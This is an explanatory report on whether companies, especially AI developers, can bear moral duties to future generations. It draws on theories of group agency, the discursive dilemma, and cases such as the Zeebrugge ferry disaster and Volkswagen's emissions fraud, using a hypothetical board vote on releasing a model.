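# Can companies owe moral obligations to future generations? Collective duty, staff responsibility and AI developers

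## What does it mean for a company to owe something to people not yet born?

The question of whether a company can have moral obligations to future generations combines two philosophical debates. The first is about whether an organisation can have duties of its own, or whether only the people in it can. The second is about whether anyone alive now can owe anything to people who do not exist yet. Most of the writing that joins the two debates comes from business ethics, with examples largely from energy, climate and the loss of species. Companies that build advanced AI now face the same question.

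Suppose the nine directors of an AI developer meet in October 2026 to decide whether to release a new model. Their engineers report a small chance that, once hospitals, water companies and power grids have built the model into their systems, a flaw nobody can detect today will spread into equipment that will still be running at the end of the century. If that happens, the people it hurts will include some born in 2100. The youngest director is 45 and would be 119 by then, so the directors will almost certainly never meet these people. Do the directors, or does the company, owe them anything?

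Whether a company owes something to people not yet born involves three questions. The first is who can bear the duty, which could be the company itself, its directors and staff as individuals, or both. The second is whom they would owe it to, which might be the people born in 2100 or no one in particular. The third is how the company's duty, if it has one, divides among the people who work there, from the chair of the board to an engineer who tested one component.

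A person can give different answers to whether a company can have duties, whether anyone can owe duties to people not yet born, and whether a company's duties fall on its staff. A director might accept that the company has duties to its customers but deny that anyone can owe anything to people who do not exist. An engineer might feel sure that the people of 2100 have a claim against her personally, but think it confused to say that the company owes them something too. The company's lawyer might agree that the company has a duty to the people of 2100 but deny that any of it falls on him.

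In this report, an AI developer is a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks across many subjects. In late 2026 the clearest examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek should be included too. A firm that only builds products on another company's model does not count.

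### Who could bear the duty

In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List uses "group agent" to mean an organised collective that pursues goals as an agent in its own right, over and above its members. Such a group forms its own beliefs and goals through a decision procedure and acts on them. The standard example is a company whose board votes under fixed rules, but List also counts courts, churches, universities and states.

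An unorganised group has no shared procedure for deciding what to do. List gives the example of pedestrians whose paths happen to converge, causing a stampede in which people get hurt. The pedestrians, the police and the local government all did nothing wrong, so he sees no one to hold responsible, just as there would be no one to hold responsible for an earthquake. Companies can also form an unorganised group. Competing AI developers with no shared procedure for deciding what to release are, in this respect, more like the pedestrians than a company board.

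The American philosopher Peter French had drawn much the same distinction decades earlier, between aggregates and conglomerates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives as examples of aggregates a crowd at a car accident and people who merely share a characteristic, such as veterans of the Korean War. Conglomerates have procedures for making decisions and admitting new members, which is why a university remains the same university after every professor and student has left. The distinction is not sharp, and small clubs and teams are borderline cases. In *The central distinction in the theory of corporate moral personhood*, Pfeiffer (1990) criticized French for using it to classify business corporations, but not lynch mobs, as moral persons, and objected that the theory lacked an empirical basis.

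This ability to outlast members matters a good deal in the board's case, because the directors will be dead by 2100 but the company may still exist. If it does, it will be the only party to the decision that the injured people could still confront. It can be hard to tell whether a company has survived, since companies merge, split and buy one another. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a test for criminal cases, under which today's company is the one that committed the crime if and only if it still has the organisational shortcoming that led to it.

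Collectivists hold that some groups bear moral obligations or blame of their own, beyond those of their members, while individualists hold that only individual persons do. *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, by Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, presents philosophers on both sides. Tobey Scharding argues from Kant's ethics that responsibility is inalienable, so a corporation cannot take over responsibility for what its members did, and that business ethicists should trace how each person contributed to what the firm did. Jon Garthoff thinks companies do have obligations, because their procedures amount to group deliberation and group action. But he denies that they have moral standing of their own or moral rights, since they feel neither pleasure nor pain, and contrasts them with infants, who have rights but no obligations.

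List's main illustration is the 1987 sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry travelling from Zeebrugge to Dover, in which almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, sloppy from top to bottom. Yet the courts found nobody legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths, because the law required a liable individual and the sloppiness belonged to the organisation. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that the total blame individuals bear for a harm is less than seems due.

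List, who is a collectivist, warns against concluding that the company must have been to blame because no individual was. Individualism leaves undesirable gaps in responsibility, but that does not make collectivism true. Perhaps morality simply has gaps, and an individualist can say that a ferry disaster in which no person did wrong would be like the stampede. The same warning applies to the board. It may be convenient to hold the company responsible because no living person will be left to blame in 2100, but the collectivist still needs an independent argument that a company is the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.

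Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to bring about or prevent something, such as the ferry company's obligation to make its next crossing safe. Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame or liability for something already done, such as the deaths of 1987. Most philosophers who write about collective responsibility have the backward-looking kind in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), although interest in the forward-looking kind has grown. Forward-looking responsibility raises fewer doubts about what sort of thing a group is, because it concerns what a group can be expected to do and leaves blame aside. But it raises practical questions, such as whether the job of preventing a harm should go to whoever caused the danger or to whoever is best able to stop it.

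In October 2026 the directors' responsibility is still forward-looking, and they can delay or cancel the release or pay for more tests. Any blame for the harm in 2100 will come after they have died. Someone could therefore believe both that the directors have a serious obligation now and that, when the harm occurs, nobody alive can be held to account for breaching it.

### To whom they would owe it

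A duty is directed if it is owed to someone in particular, and undirected if it is not. A borrower has a directed duty to repay her lender, and she wrongs the lender if she keeps the money. A librarian may have an undirected duty to keep the last copy of an ancient poem from burning, even if its loss would wrong no one. The board might have a directed duty of care to the people born in 2100, or an undirected duty to help preserve humanity.

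The directed version faces an old objection. The American philosopher Richard De George wrote in 1981, "Future generations by definition do not exist now," and concluded that they cannot now have anything, including rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that people born in 2100 will have rights once they exist, that their interests at that time will determine what those rights are, and that what people do today can damage those interests. If severely frustrating someone's interests can violate her rights, then a decision made in 2026 can violate rights that come into being in 2100. De George's premise is true, but his conclusion bears on present action only if existing rights alone can constrain it, and he would need a separate argument for that.

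So the fact that the victims live later does not by itself defeat a directed duty. The non-identity problem is a harder objection. Releasing a widely used model would probably change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. A choice that changes who is born seems to leave no one worse off than they would have been.

Directed duties have another limit. Suppose instead that the failure kills everyone in 2060. The company would wrong the people alive then, many of them not yet born when the board voted. But it would wrong nobody from 2100, because nobody would be born that year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that possible people have no right to be brought into existence, and an account based only on the rights of future people cannot explain why it matters that future people exist at all. Anyone who thinks the loss of all later generations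 would be a large part of what was wrong with the release needs to explain that wrong by something besides duties to those generations.

An undirected duty, one owed to no one in particular, would be enough, and so might a duty owed to people other than those not yet born. Several philosophers, among them Annette Baier and Janna Thompson, have developed the idea that people alive now owe respect to the valuable things their predecessors handed down and to the future-oriented projects of their contemporaries, and so must not wilfully destroy what those projects depend on. Future people benefit from this obligation, but it is owed to the living and the dead. It fits the board's case imperfectly, because directors who accept a small chance of an accident are not wilfully destroying anything. The obligation would have to cover recklessness as well to give them much guidance.

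How far away the people are may matter too. Future people are all those who will be born after the decision in question, at any distance in time: a baby born in 2027 is one, and so is somebody alive in the year 3415. That second date comes from the management scholar Daniel Arenas, who asks in Esade's *Why firms are unable to think about future generations* how anyone can expect managers to take into account obligations to people living then. He would rather have companies think about the next generations. These are the nearest future people, whose lives will overlap with those of people alive now, such as the children that today's schoolchildren will have. (Arenas's own wording also lets in people who come shortly after.)

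People born in 2100 are hard to classify. No current director will be alive then, but a baby born in 2026 will be 74, so people born in 2100 still belong to the next generations if we measure from today's infants. His point about distance concerns motivation. Managers find it hard to care about the people of 3415 and so may neglect a duty to them, but this doesn't settle whether the duty exists.

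### How it would divide among the staff

If a company owes something to the people of 2100, it can act on that obligation only through its staff, so someone has to do the testing, write the warning or vote against the release. But each employee does not necessarily bear a share of the company's obligation, or of its blame if it fails. List allows that in limiting cases a group could be responsible for an outcome while none of its members bears any responsibility.

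Philosophers who assign a group's responsibility to its individual members disagree about how to divide it. Joel Feinberg and Larry May would do so in proportion to what each person contributed, so the leaders of a looting mob would bear more than the stragglers. Michael Zimmerman holds every willing participant fully responsible. In one of his examples, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle below, and he finds it absurd that each would be less responsible because another person helped. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that both positions concern loose groups. Neither automatically applies to an organisation with a board, managers and job descriptions.

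An individualist starts from what each director and engineer owes, and "the company's duty" is at most a name for the total. On this view, there is no separate company obligation to divide among them. The engineer and the lawyer in the example could therefore agree about who should do what and disagree completely about why.

### How the two debates met

The debates about corporate moral responsibility and about future generations took their modern shape at about the same time, then developed separately for some twenty years. French published "The Corporation as a Moral Person" in 1979, arguing that a company can have intentions of its own. At least one philosopher was working on both subjects then. De George, whose objection to the rights of future generations appears above, read a paper entitled "Can Corporations Have Moral Responsibility?" at a colloquium in Ohio in March 1979, later printed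 in the University of Dayton Review's *Proceedings of the 8th Annual Philosophy Colloquium* (1981). Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* followed in 1984, and its treatment of the non-identity problem still frames the discussion of future people. Business ethicists were slow to consider what companies owe future generations. Jeurissen and Keijzers (2004), in *Future Generations and Business Ethics*, described this responsibility as "all but neglected" in their field and proposed that firms count future generations among their stakeholders. Their bibliography includes Parfit's book but nothing by French. Arenas and Rodrigo (2013), in *The Challenge of Future Generations for Business Ethics*, thought the philosophical difficulties serious enough to recommend that their colleagues concentrate on overlapping generations. Tim Mulgan, one of the philosophers whom Mansell and colleagues introduce,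 has since asked which theory of corporate agency people today should hand down, given that their descendants may live in a world broken by climate change or one in which digital beings have replaced humans. He answers that only groups that have proved morally reliable should count as agents.

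## Can a company make a decision that is not just its members' decision?

When a board votes to release a model, people say the company decided to release it. Collectivists need that to be literally true. If it only means that most of the directors wanted the release, then any obligation that came with the decision belongs to those directors, and the company owes nothing further.

### The structure behind a company's decision

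Peter French thought a company could literally make a decision of its own because it has what he called an internal decision structure. One part is an organisation chart, which sets out the posts in the company and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. Some rules concern procedure, for example that a release needs the votes of five of the nine directors at a properly called meeting. Others concern policy, for example that the company releases only models that have passed its tests. French held that when people in the right posts follow the rules, "some directors raised their hands" and "the company decided to release its model" are both true descriptions of the same event.

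On this account, the company's reasons need not be anyone's personal reasons. One director may vote for the release because it will help hospitals, another because she owns shares, and a third because he wants the meeting to end. The company's reason is the policy that the vote carries out. If five directors agree over dinner to release the model, that is not yet a company decision.

Writing down an organization chart and some rules is not enough to make a group act as one. In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, the business ethicist Alan Strudler (2023) imagines drawing up a chart that gives posts to himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that allows him to commit a crime. He then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. Nobody would think the three of them had done it together. In a real company the staff do follow the chart, but then what matters is whatever ties them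 to it, and Strudler complains that French never explains this.

List begins with agents in general. He defines an agent as anything that meets three conditions:

- Representation: it has states that encode how things are, as a person's beliefs do.
- Motivation: it has states that encode how it would like things to be, as a person's goals or desires do.
- Action: it responds to information from its surroundings and acts on them, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

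Even a thermostat can pass this test, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off. An AI developer passes in a more sophisticated way, with its test reports, its published aims and its power to release or withhold a model. Philip Pettit, who developed the theory with List, likewise writes in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation* that corporations and other corporate bodies are agents "in a straightforward sense".

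List deliberately defines agency broadly, to capture what people, animals, robots and companies have in common. A thermostat can meet his definition without being responsible for anything. For responsibility, he also requires that an agent can judge its choices morally and act on those judgments, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. Whether a company can make moral judgments is a separate problem. Shared activity also doesn't always create a new agent. For example, two friends carrying a wardrobe downstairs have a common plan, but they don't form a third agent.

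List uses scientific practice to answer sceptics who say that calling a company an agent is just a convenient way of talking. If scientists cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, there is good reason to think that it has the property, unless something else counts against it. Physicists believe in forces on similar grounds. Social scientists cannot explain what some groups do without treating them as agents, so there is good reason to think that those groups really are agents. List's examples are economists, who explain firms as agents that maximise expected profit, and theorists of international relations, who modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game.

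The weak point in List's argument is the claim that social scientists cannot do without group agents. Economists who study executive bonuses do without them, explaining what a firm does by the incentives of the people in it. Treating the firm as an agent is often quicker, but that does not make it indispensable. To show that it is, List needs cases in which someone who knew what every member thought would still get the group's decision wrong.

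### A release that every member opposes

Suppose the nine directors hand the decision to a release committee of Grace, Dan and Paul. The company's rules allow a release only if the tests were adequate, the safeguards will hold and any errors are reversible. All three accept the rule but disagree about the facts.

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards hold? | Errors reversible? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
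| Grace | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paul | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member rejects one condition, so each opposes the release. But every condition has two votes out of three. If the committee votes on the conditions and then applies the rule, it will release a model that Grace, Dan and Paul all think it should keep back. If it votes directly on the release, it will refuse unanimously but struggle to explain why, because each condition has a majority who think it was met.

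The example adapts a hypothetical court case that List traces to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, writing in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. He is liable only if he did the thing in question, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore gets two votes out of three, which makes the defendant liable although no judge thinks he is. Pettit named this the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on the reasons for a decision support a decision that the majority rejects.

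List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is general. The philosopher Lars Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, restates their theorem before attacking what they made of it. When the questions before a group are logically connected, no voting procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of views, so long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
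- Collective rationality: the views it gives the group are also complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: it gives every member's views equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

A group therefore has to give something up. The release committee could require more than a simple majority. With four questions to settle, the three conditions and the release itself, consistency requires more than three quarters of the votes, which on a committee of three means everyone. The committee would then refuse the release but have no view on whether the tests were adequate. It could instead hope that its members can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no. That fails here because each of the three members is alone in rejecting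 some condition and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. The committee could also let one person decide, but the decision would then be that person's.

List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, and discuss several ways to do it. Under the premise-based procedure, members vote on the conditions and the results determine the decision, whatever the members think of it. The committee would therefore release the model. Another method is to adopt the consistent set of answers that overturns the fewest individual ones. Releasing the model would overturn six of the twelve individual answers in the table. Withholding it because one condition failed would overturn only four, whichever condition that was, so the committee would withhold it and need a tie-break to choose which condition to treat as failed.

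The same three people with the same opinions have now released the model under one procedure and kept it back under another. Someone who knew everything that Grace, Dan and Paul believed could not predict the decision without also knowing the procedure. List's argument needs this point, but it also needs more. An individualist who knows the procedure can predict the release too, and can explain it without mentioning a committee's beliefs, by saying that three people cast these votes and a rule they had accepted turned the votes into a release. The table shows that a group can decide something that none of its members wants, but it takes a further step to conclude that there is another agent who does want it.

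List distinguishes what an action depends on from whose action it is. When a person posts a letter, the action depends on her muscles and visual cortex, but she is the one who decided to post it. Similarly, he thinks the release depends entirely on what the members did but is still the committee's act. The analogy is strained because muscles, unlike committee members, have no opinions about what they are doing. List acknowledges this difference but replies that posting the letter would still be her act even if part of her brain were replaced by a device that was itself an agent. That seems right if the device only does what that part of the brain did, but it is less clear for a committee member who understands the whole decision and can try to change it.

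### The ferry and the missing blame

Philosophers care whether the committee is a further agent because they want somebody to be answerable when things go wrong. *Responsibility Incorporated* (Pettit 2007) opens with the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the courts with no individual to punish in proportion to the deaths. The ship had left Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. The captain had no warning light on the bridge and assumed they were shut, and managers ashore had dismissed captains' requests for such a light. These lapses, each a familiar kind of failure at work, together caused the sinking.

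The release committee case also leaves a gap in responsibility. If a person must have supported a decision to be to blame for it, then nobody on the committee is to blame for the release, however much harm it does. The ferry case differs because the company never voted to sail with the doors open. It failed because people did not do or check certain things, and the discursive dilemma does little to explain that kind of failure. Pettit needs the ferry case to show why corporate responsibility would be worth having, and the committee case to show that it is possible.

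List warns that such a gap does not prove the group responsible, and reports a subtler suggestion from the philosopher Hein Duijf that a gap gives us reason to reconsider some part of our theory of responsibility, but doesn't show which part. We could deny that there is a gap, hold groups responsible, or change the standard for individuals. Changing the standard for individuals looks quite easy in the committee's case. Grace knew the rule when she voted that the safeguards would hold, so perhaps she can be to blame for what her vote helped to bring about, even though she opposed the release.

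List also proposes that companies in dangerous businesses should have to prove, before they get a licence, that they have procedures for making moral judgments and acting on them. If the ferry company had no such procedures, he says, it should never have been running ferries. The proposal makes sense only if some companies are not yet fit to bear responsibility. Under French's theory, a company needs only an organisational chart and some rules to be responsible, whereas under List's, its fitness has to be established case by case.

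### Group talk as shorthand

Individualists deny that a group has attitudes beyond those of its members. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that when people ascribe beliefs and attitudes to groups, "these ways of speaking are plainly metaphorical". For him, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List accepts this reading for the working class, which has no procedure for making decisions. But it fails for the release committee. "The committee judged that the model should go out" cannot mean that all or most members thought so, because none did. Quinton would need a longer translation that mentioned the rule and the votes.

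Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can literally bear responsibility, so a statement that blames a company must be short for some statement about people, however complicated. Nothing in the table refutes this, but it does show that the full statement may be very complicated. A list of who did what on the night the ferry sailed might leave out the sloppiness that the inquiry found at every level of the company.

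In 1983 the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez defended the individualist view by arguing that a person is morally responsible for an act only if it originated in him, meaning that he formed the intention and carried it out with a body he directly controls. A company has no body, so when an AI developer releases a model, an engineer presses the key. Even if the company formed the intention, the engineer carried it out. No single agent did both, so by Velasquez's argument the company is not responsible.

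A collectivist can answer that people are often responsible for what other people's bodies do. For example, a man who hires a killer is guilty of murder though he never touched the victim. Velasquez can reply that the man used his own body to hand over the money, while the company did nothing with a body of its own. They disagree about whether an agent must use its own body at some point in order to act. Velasquez's requirement describes ordinary human action well, but the collectivist is asking whether there is another kind of action, and a more careful description of the ordinary kind will not answer that question.

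### Voting to block

Moen's objection is more damaging because he starts from the collectivists' own example. The discursive dilemma arises only if members vote sincerely, and Moen thinks they often have good reason not to. Suppose Grace cares more about stopping the release than about any of the conditions. She believes the safeguards will hold, but she knows Dan will vote that they won't, so she votes the same way.

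| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards hold? | Errors reversible? | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | No | No (believes yes) | Yes | |
| Dan | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Paul | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | No release |

One insincere vote has stopped the release, and Dan or Paul could have done the same. Any member could therefore have prevented the decision to release, even though the procedure seemed to force it on them.

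Moen's own example is a committee of three academics deciding whether to give a junior colleague tenure, which requires her to be both a good researcher and a good teacher. He compares three ways of resolving an inconsistent result: putting the reasons first, putting the conclusion first, and adopting the nearest consistent set of answers. If the members care most about the outcome, they vote so that she is refused under all three. If they care most about the reasons, they vote so that she gets tenure under all three. The result therefore depends on the members' preferences, not on the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own. In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024), Moen concludes that members are morally responsible for what their group comes to believe and do, because they control it.

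How much of this applies to a real company depends on how it makes decisions. Moen assumes that each voter knows how many of the others will support each condition, but on this committee his argument works even with a secret ballot. Grace can vote no on every condition without knowing how the others will vote, because a release needs every condition to pass and an extra no can never help it. Secrecy may also help her, because nobody can reproach her for a vote they cannot see. If all three members reason as she does, the committee will unanimously record that the tests were inadequate, the safeguards weak and the errors irreversible, although two of the three believed the opposite each time.

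Moen makes a similar argument about a political party of three people, who all believe that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they also vote to reject the science, and the party officially denies what all its members believe. Moen says that we can't make sense of this by treating the party as a believer, and that the explanation lies with the members. He is right about the explanation, but the party's spokesmen will repeat the denial and its policies will rest on it. Since no member believes it, it is hard to see whose position it is if it isn't the party's.

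Roles that demand honest answers are a bigger problem for Moen's argument. Suppose Grace is the company's chief tester and signs her answers as a professional statement, which a regulator may check. A false answer could end her career. Moen accepts that if members care more about honesty than about getting their way on any question, the procedure does determine what the group decides, and the group controls its own views as List and Pettit claim. But he doubts that anyone can get members to care that much about honesty. List and Pettit suggest a culture in which colleagues approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen replies that colleagues are unlikely to disapprove of a tactical vote that gives most of them what they wanted. His reply is persuasive for a committee whose members all want to stop the release, but less so when the penalty comes from a regulator who has no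 stake in the result. How often people on such committees vote tactically is an empirical question that can't be settled by an argument from incentives.

The control Grace keeps is also odd. If she could have stopped the release only by signing a statement she believed was false, blaming her for the release means blaming her for not lying.

In a large company, the decision may pass through departments that never meet. Suppose Paul's department reports only on the tests, Grace's only on the safeguards and Dan's only on whether errors are reversible. Each believes their own condition is met and reports yes, so the company releases the model although all three oppose it. Any one of them could have stopped the release with a false report, without needing a second vote. But they would want to stop it only if they knew about problems in the other departments, and often they won't know. If Paul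 sees only test results, he may have no opinion about the release and therefore no reason to misreport.

Moen's argument is weakest here. The members still have the power to stop the release, but nobody knows enough to use it. An individualist can point to the manager who designed the process, or to an executive who could have asked to see all the evidence together. Sometimes there is such a person, but there may not be if the process developed piecemeal over twenty years, and then it is much more natural to say that the company decided.

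### Who is Volkswagen?

Strudler's objection, published in the journal *Law and Philosophy*, does not depend on Moen's. He grants for the sake of argument that group agents exist and that the discursive dilemma proves it, but he doubts that a large corporation is one of them.

His main case is Volkswagen. Its engineers, directed by managers, built devices that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and made its exhaust look cleaner than it was. The company blamed "a small group of engineers", according to *Are Corporations Moral Agents?* (Shepherd, 2015). *Lie of Emission* reports that Volkswagen's American chief executive, Michael Horn, told Congress that the device "was not a corporate decision" and pointed out that no board meeting had approved it. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty in the United States, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Who Is Responsible for Corporate Misconduct?*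 puts the cost at more than $4.3 billion.

Horn's defence is a problem for French. If an act is the company's only when it follows the company's rules, companies will hardly ever commit fraud, because their rules hardly ever authorise it. French could reply that a company's policy includes whatever it expects and rewards in practice. Shepherd, citing *New York Times* reporting, mentions an institutional commitment to aggression at Volkswagen and a fear of powerful people on the engineering teams. Such a policy would never appear on an organisation chart, and it would be hard to say exactly what it permitted.

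Strudler does not believe the story about rogue engineers. He thinks the managers and the engineers they enlisted were responsible, perhaps as a group agent, but that Volkswagen was not. If "Volkswagen" means its management, then blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the management. If it means everyone who works there, then it includes people who fit windscreens and cook in the canteen, who knew nothing about the devices and had no say in them. He compares the case to three pirates who seize a ship, enslave its crew and agree to turn south. One of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. The pirates turned the ship, and it would be absurd to say that everyone on board did.

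Strudler rejects three accounts of what might tie the canteen cook to the fraud. Pettit suggests that employees commit themselves to their leaders' authority, but an electrician who accepts orders about wiring has no reason to commit herself to anything more, least of all a crime. French relies on employment, so Strudler imagines Gustav, who trims Volkswagen's trees as an employee, loses his job, and returns to trim the same trees as a contractor. It seems arbitrary that the trimming should stop being Volkswagen's act when only his contract has changed. The philosopher Michael Bratman points to the reasons a firm's rule-makers give everyone else, such as having to do their jobs to get paid, and to a minimal level of cooperation with the rules. But Gustav has such reasons as a contractor too, and he cooperates about as much as a worker who fits car seats. Strudler also considers whether Volkswagen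 is different because German law gives workers a voice in running large companies. He doubts that this gives them much influence but leaves the question open.

A collectivist can drop the argument's assumption that a group agent is made of people and that each of them needs some tie to what it decides. French's university outlasts its professors and students, which suggests that it is not simply a set of people. If a company is a lasting set of procedures, offices and assets, the canteen cook, like Gustav, can work for it without being an author of its frauds.

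The claim that blaming Volkswagen is redundant is also weaker than it looks. "The management was responsible" might mean that each manager was, but then the problem from the ferry disaster returns, because the blame each individual deserves may not add up to the full blame for what happened. Or it might mean that the managers were responsible as a group with its own way of deciding, which is already collectivism about a group smaller than the company. Strudler is prepared to accept that.

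Because of this difference in size, an AI developer's board or release committee might, on Strudler's view, owe something to the people of 2100, but the company as a whole could not. He thinks corporations should not be prosecuted, since they have done nothing to deserve punishment. He would still let victims collect from company funds when managers do wrong in the course of their jobs, because people who buy shares accept that risk. So if the developer is still in business in 2100, it could have to pay people its model injures, even though the company itself never wronged them.

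## Can a company understand a moral reason and act on it?

A cat that kills a robin has a goal, some idea of where the robin is and the skill to catch it. The cat is an agent by List's definition, but nobody thinks it had a duty to leave the bird alone. If an AI developer is an agent only in the way a cat is, it has no moral obligations to its customers, let alone to people born in 2100.

### What a cat lacks

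List argues that an agent can be held responsible only if it also has moral agency, relevant information and free choice. A moral agent must be able to judge right and wrong, which a cat can't do, and must let those judgments guide what it does. It must also have the information those judgments require, or be reasonably able to find it.

These conditions concern blame, but a similar test applies to duties. In *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, de Haan (2023) argues that it would be unfair to demand that a young child respond to moral reasons she cannot understand, and that a moral theory's basic principles should not be unfair. So anyone who bears a duty must be able to grasp moral reasons, connect them with the evidence and control their behaviour accordingly.

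List thinks a company's procedures can make moral judgments. Suppose the AI developer's rules require an ethics panel to report on everyone a release could harm, including people not yet born. The company then makes moral judgments, but they guide what it does only if the reports can affect its decisions, for example if an adverse report can stop the release. List sees no reason why a company could not have procedures for both making moral judgments and acting on them, but whether a given company has them depends on how people have designed it.

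De Haan thinks an organised group can understand moral reasons because its members do. The members must be able to see which moral reasons bear on what the group might do and bring them into its decision-making, and the group must be able to relate those reasons to its evidence. The philosopher Frank Hindriks also requires the group to have collectively accepted a set of moral policies, which de Haan finds too strict. On de Haan's view, a two-year-old company with no written code of ethics may already understand moral reasons if any engineer can object at its release meeting, but on Hindriks's view it probably doesn't.

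List regards information as the easy condition, because a company can find out about the likely effects of its actions at least as well as any one person can. But the information may not reach the people who need it in time. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, imagine a mining company with separate departments for digging, extraction and supply. Each works to tight deadlines, and messages between them travel too slowly to affect their decisions. Each cuts costs in a way that would do no harm alone, but together the cuts erode the earth until a dam collapses and kills dozens of people. Collins and de Haan hold the company responsible because it should have known. They compare the case to the Air New Zealand crash on Mount Erebus, which killed 257 people and which Peter French traced to the airline's decision-making procedure.

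The directors in the running example know less than the mining company could have known, because nobody in 2026 can detect the flaw that will hurt people in 2100. But the engineers have reported that there may be a flaw, and a company can have a duty to be careful about a risk without knowing exactly what will go wrong.

It is harder to show that a company chooses freely. List thinks free choice requires at least that the company had a real alternative and that its own decision made the difference. The company plainly has an alternative if its board discussed delaying the release and voted against it. The second requirement excludes events that the company's decision didn't cause, such as an employee leaking the model against orders, just as a muscle spasm isn't a person's free choice. List admits that philosophers have trouble explaining how even a person's intentions cause her actions,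 but he thinks their solutions would work for companies too.

### Can a company be sorry?

The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall argues that a company cannot be blameworthy because it has no emotions. When we blame someone, we want them to feel guilty, and a company can't feel guilt.

Leffler, in *Zombies Incorporated*, compares companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like people but experience nothing. A company may have states that work like beliefs and desires, but Leffler thinks a mental state is real only if it can be experienced, so a company merely mimics an agent like us. He also appeals to our views about how companies may be treated. We think a government may close down or break up an energy company that pollutes more than its share and spreads falsehoods about the climate, but may not kill or mutilate a motorist who does the same amount of damage.

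This argument is about what people owe to companies, and Leffler says that it leaves companies' status as moral agents "mostly untouched". A critic who concludes from it that companies have no duties must also argue that only beings with feelings can have duties.

*Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, by Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, suggests approaching moral agency through the ways people blame a company and the way it responds. In 2017 a 69-year-old doctor, David Dao, was seriously hurt when he was forced off a United Airlines flight. The airline at first blamed him, which made the public angrier, as if people had expected it to recognise that it had done wrong. Psychopaths may be a counterexample to this approach, because they can discuss blame too. According to the philosopher David Shoemaker, they understand moral reasons but are not moved by them, because they cannot care about other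 people. If a company resembles a psychopath in this respect, its well-written apology is weak evidence that it can act on moral reasons.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply to this kind of objection in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017), arguing that a company can have states that function like guilt, whether or not it feels anything. A guilty person recognises that she did wrong, finds it hard to stop thinking about it, tries to make amends and is less likely to do it again. Similarly, if an AI developer's model harmed hospital patients, a review office at the company could reopen the decision to release it, keep the case open after press coverage ended, compensate the patients and rewrite the release rules.

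This reply succeeds only if guilt matters to responsibility because of what it does. Sepinwall could answer that victims want the feeling itself, and that an expression of remorse is worthless from someone who feels none. Some victims do want that, but others mainly want compensation and some assurance that the wrong won't happen again, and a company could give them both. The disagreement is about what blame is for, so a closer study of companies will not settle it.

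The reply also works only if companies have such states. A company that pays because its lawyers expect to lose in court is showing something more like fear. Guilt and fear would lead to different behavior when nobody else is likely to discover the harm, or when admitting it costs more than keeping quiet. Leffler accepts that a working equivalent of guilt could make it appropriate to blame a company, but points out that companies don't automatically have one. He would sometimes blame companies that lack it, as parents scold a child who is too young to know better, because blame may prompt the managers to set up the review office the company lacked.

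Stephanie Collins argues instead, in "I, Volkswagen" (2022), that a company can feel guilt through its members. Leffler objects that the company's distress would then matter as much as a person's, so punishing the company too harshly would be a serious moral wrong. He thinks it plainly isn't one. His objection seems hasty, because if the staff feel the distress, we already count it as theirs and need not count it again as the company's.

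Guilt comes after the act. Before a release, the directors need the company to have concern for the people at risk, or something that affects its decisions in the same way. How the company treats future people is a good test of whether it has this. Customers can sue and voters can complain, so a company that looks after them may only be protecting itself. People born in 2100 can do neither in 2026. If a risk to them leads the company to delay a profitable release, it cannot be acting out of fear of the victims, although it might still want to impress a regulator.

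### Built to make money

Someone might accept that a company can weigh moral reasons but think its purpose is fixed in advance. Most companies are founded to make a profit, and a company that cannot give up that aim will use whatever it learns about right and wrong to pursue profit.

De Haan's update argument is relevant to companies, although he developed it to show that groups without a decision procedure, such as riot mobs, cannot bear duties. He argues that a bearer of duties must control how its own goals change. It needs positive control, the ability to change its goals and act on the new ones when it learns of a moral reason to. It also needs negative control, which means that nobody else can arbitrarily decide whether it changes them.

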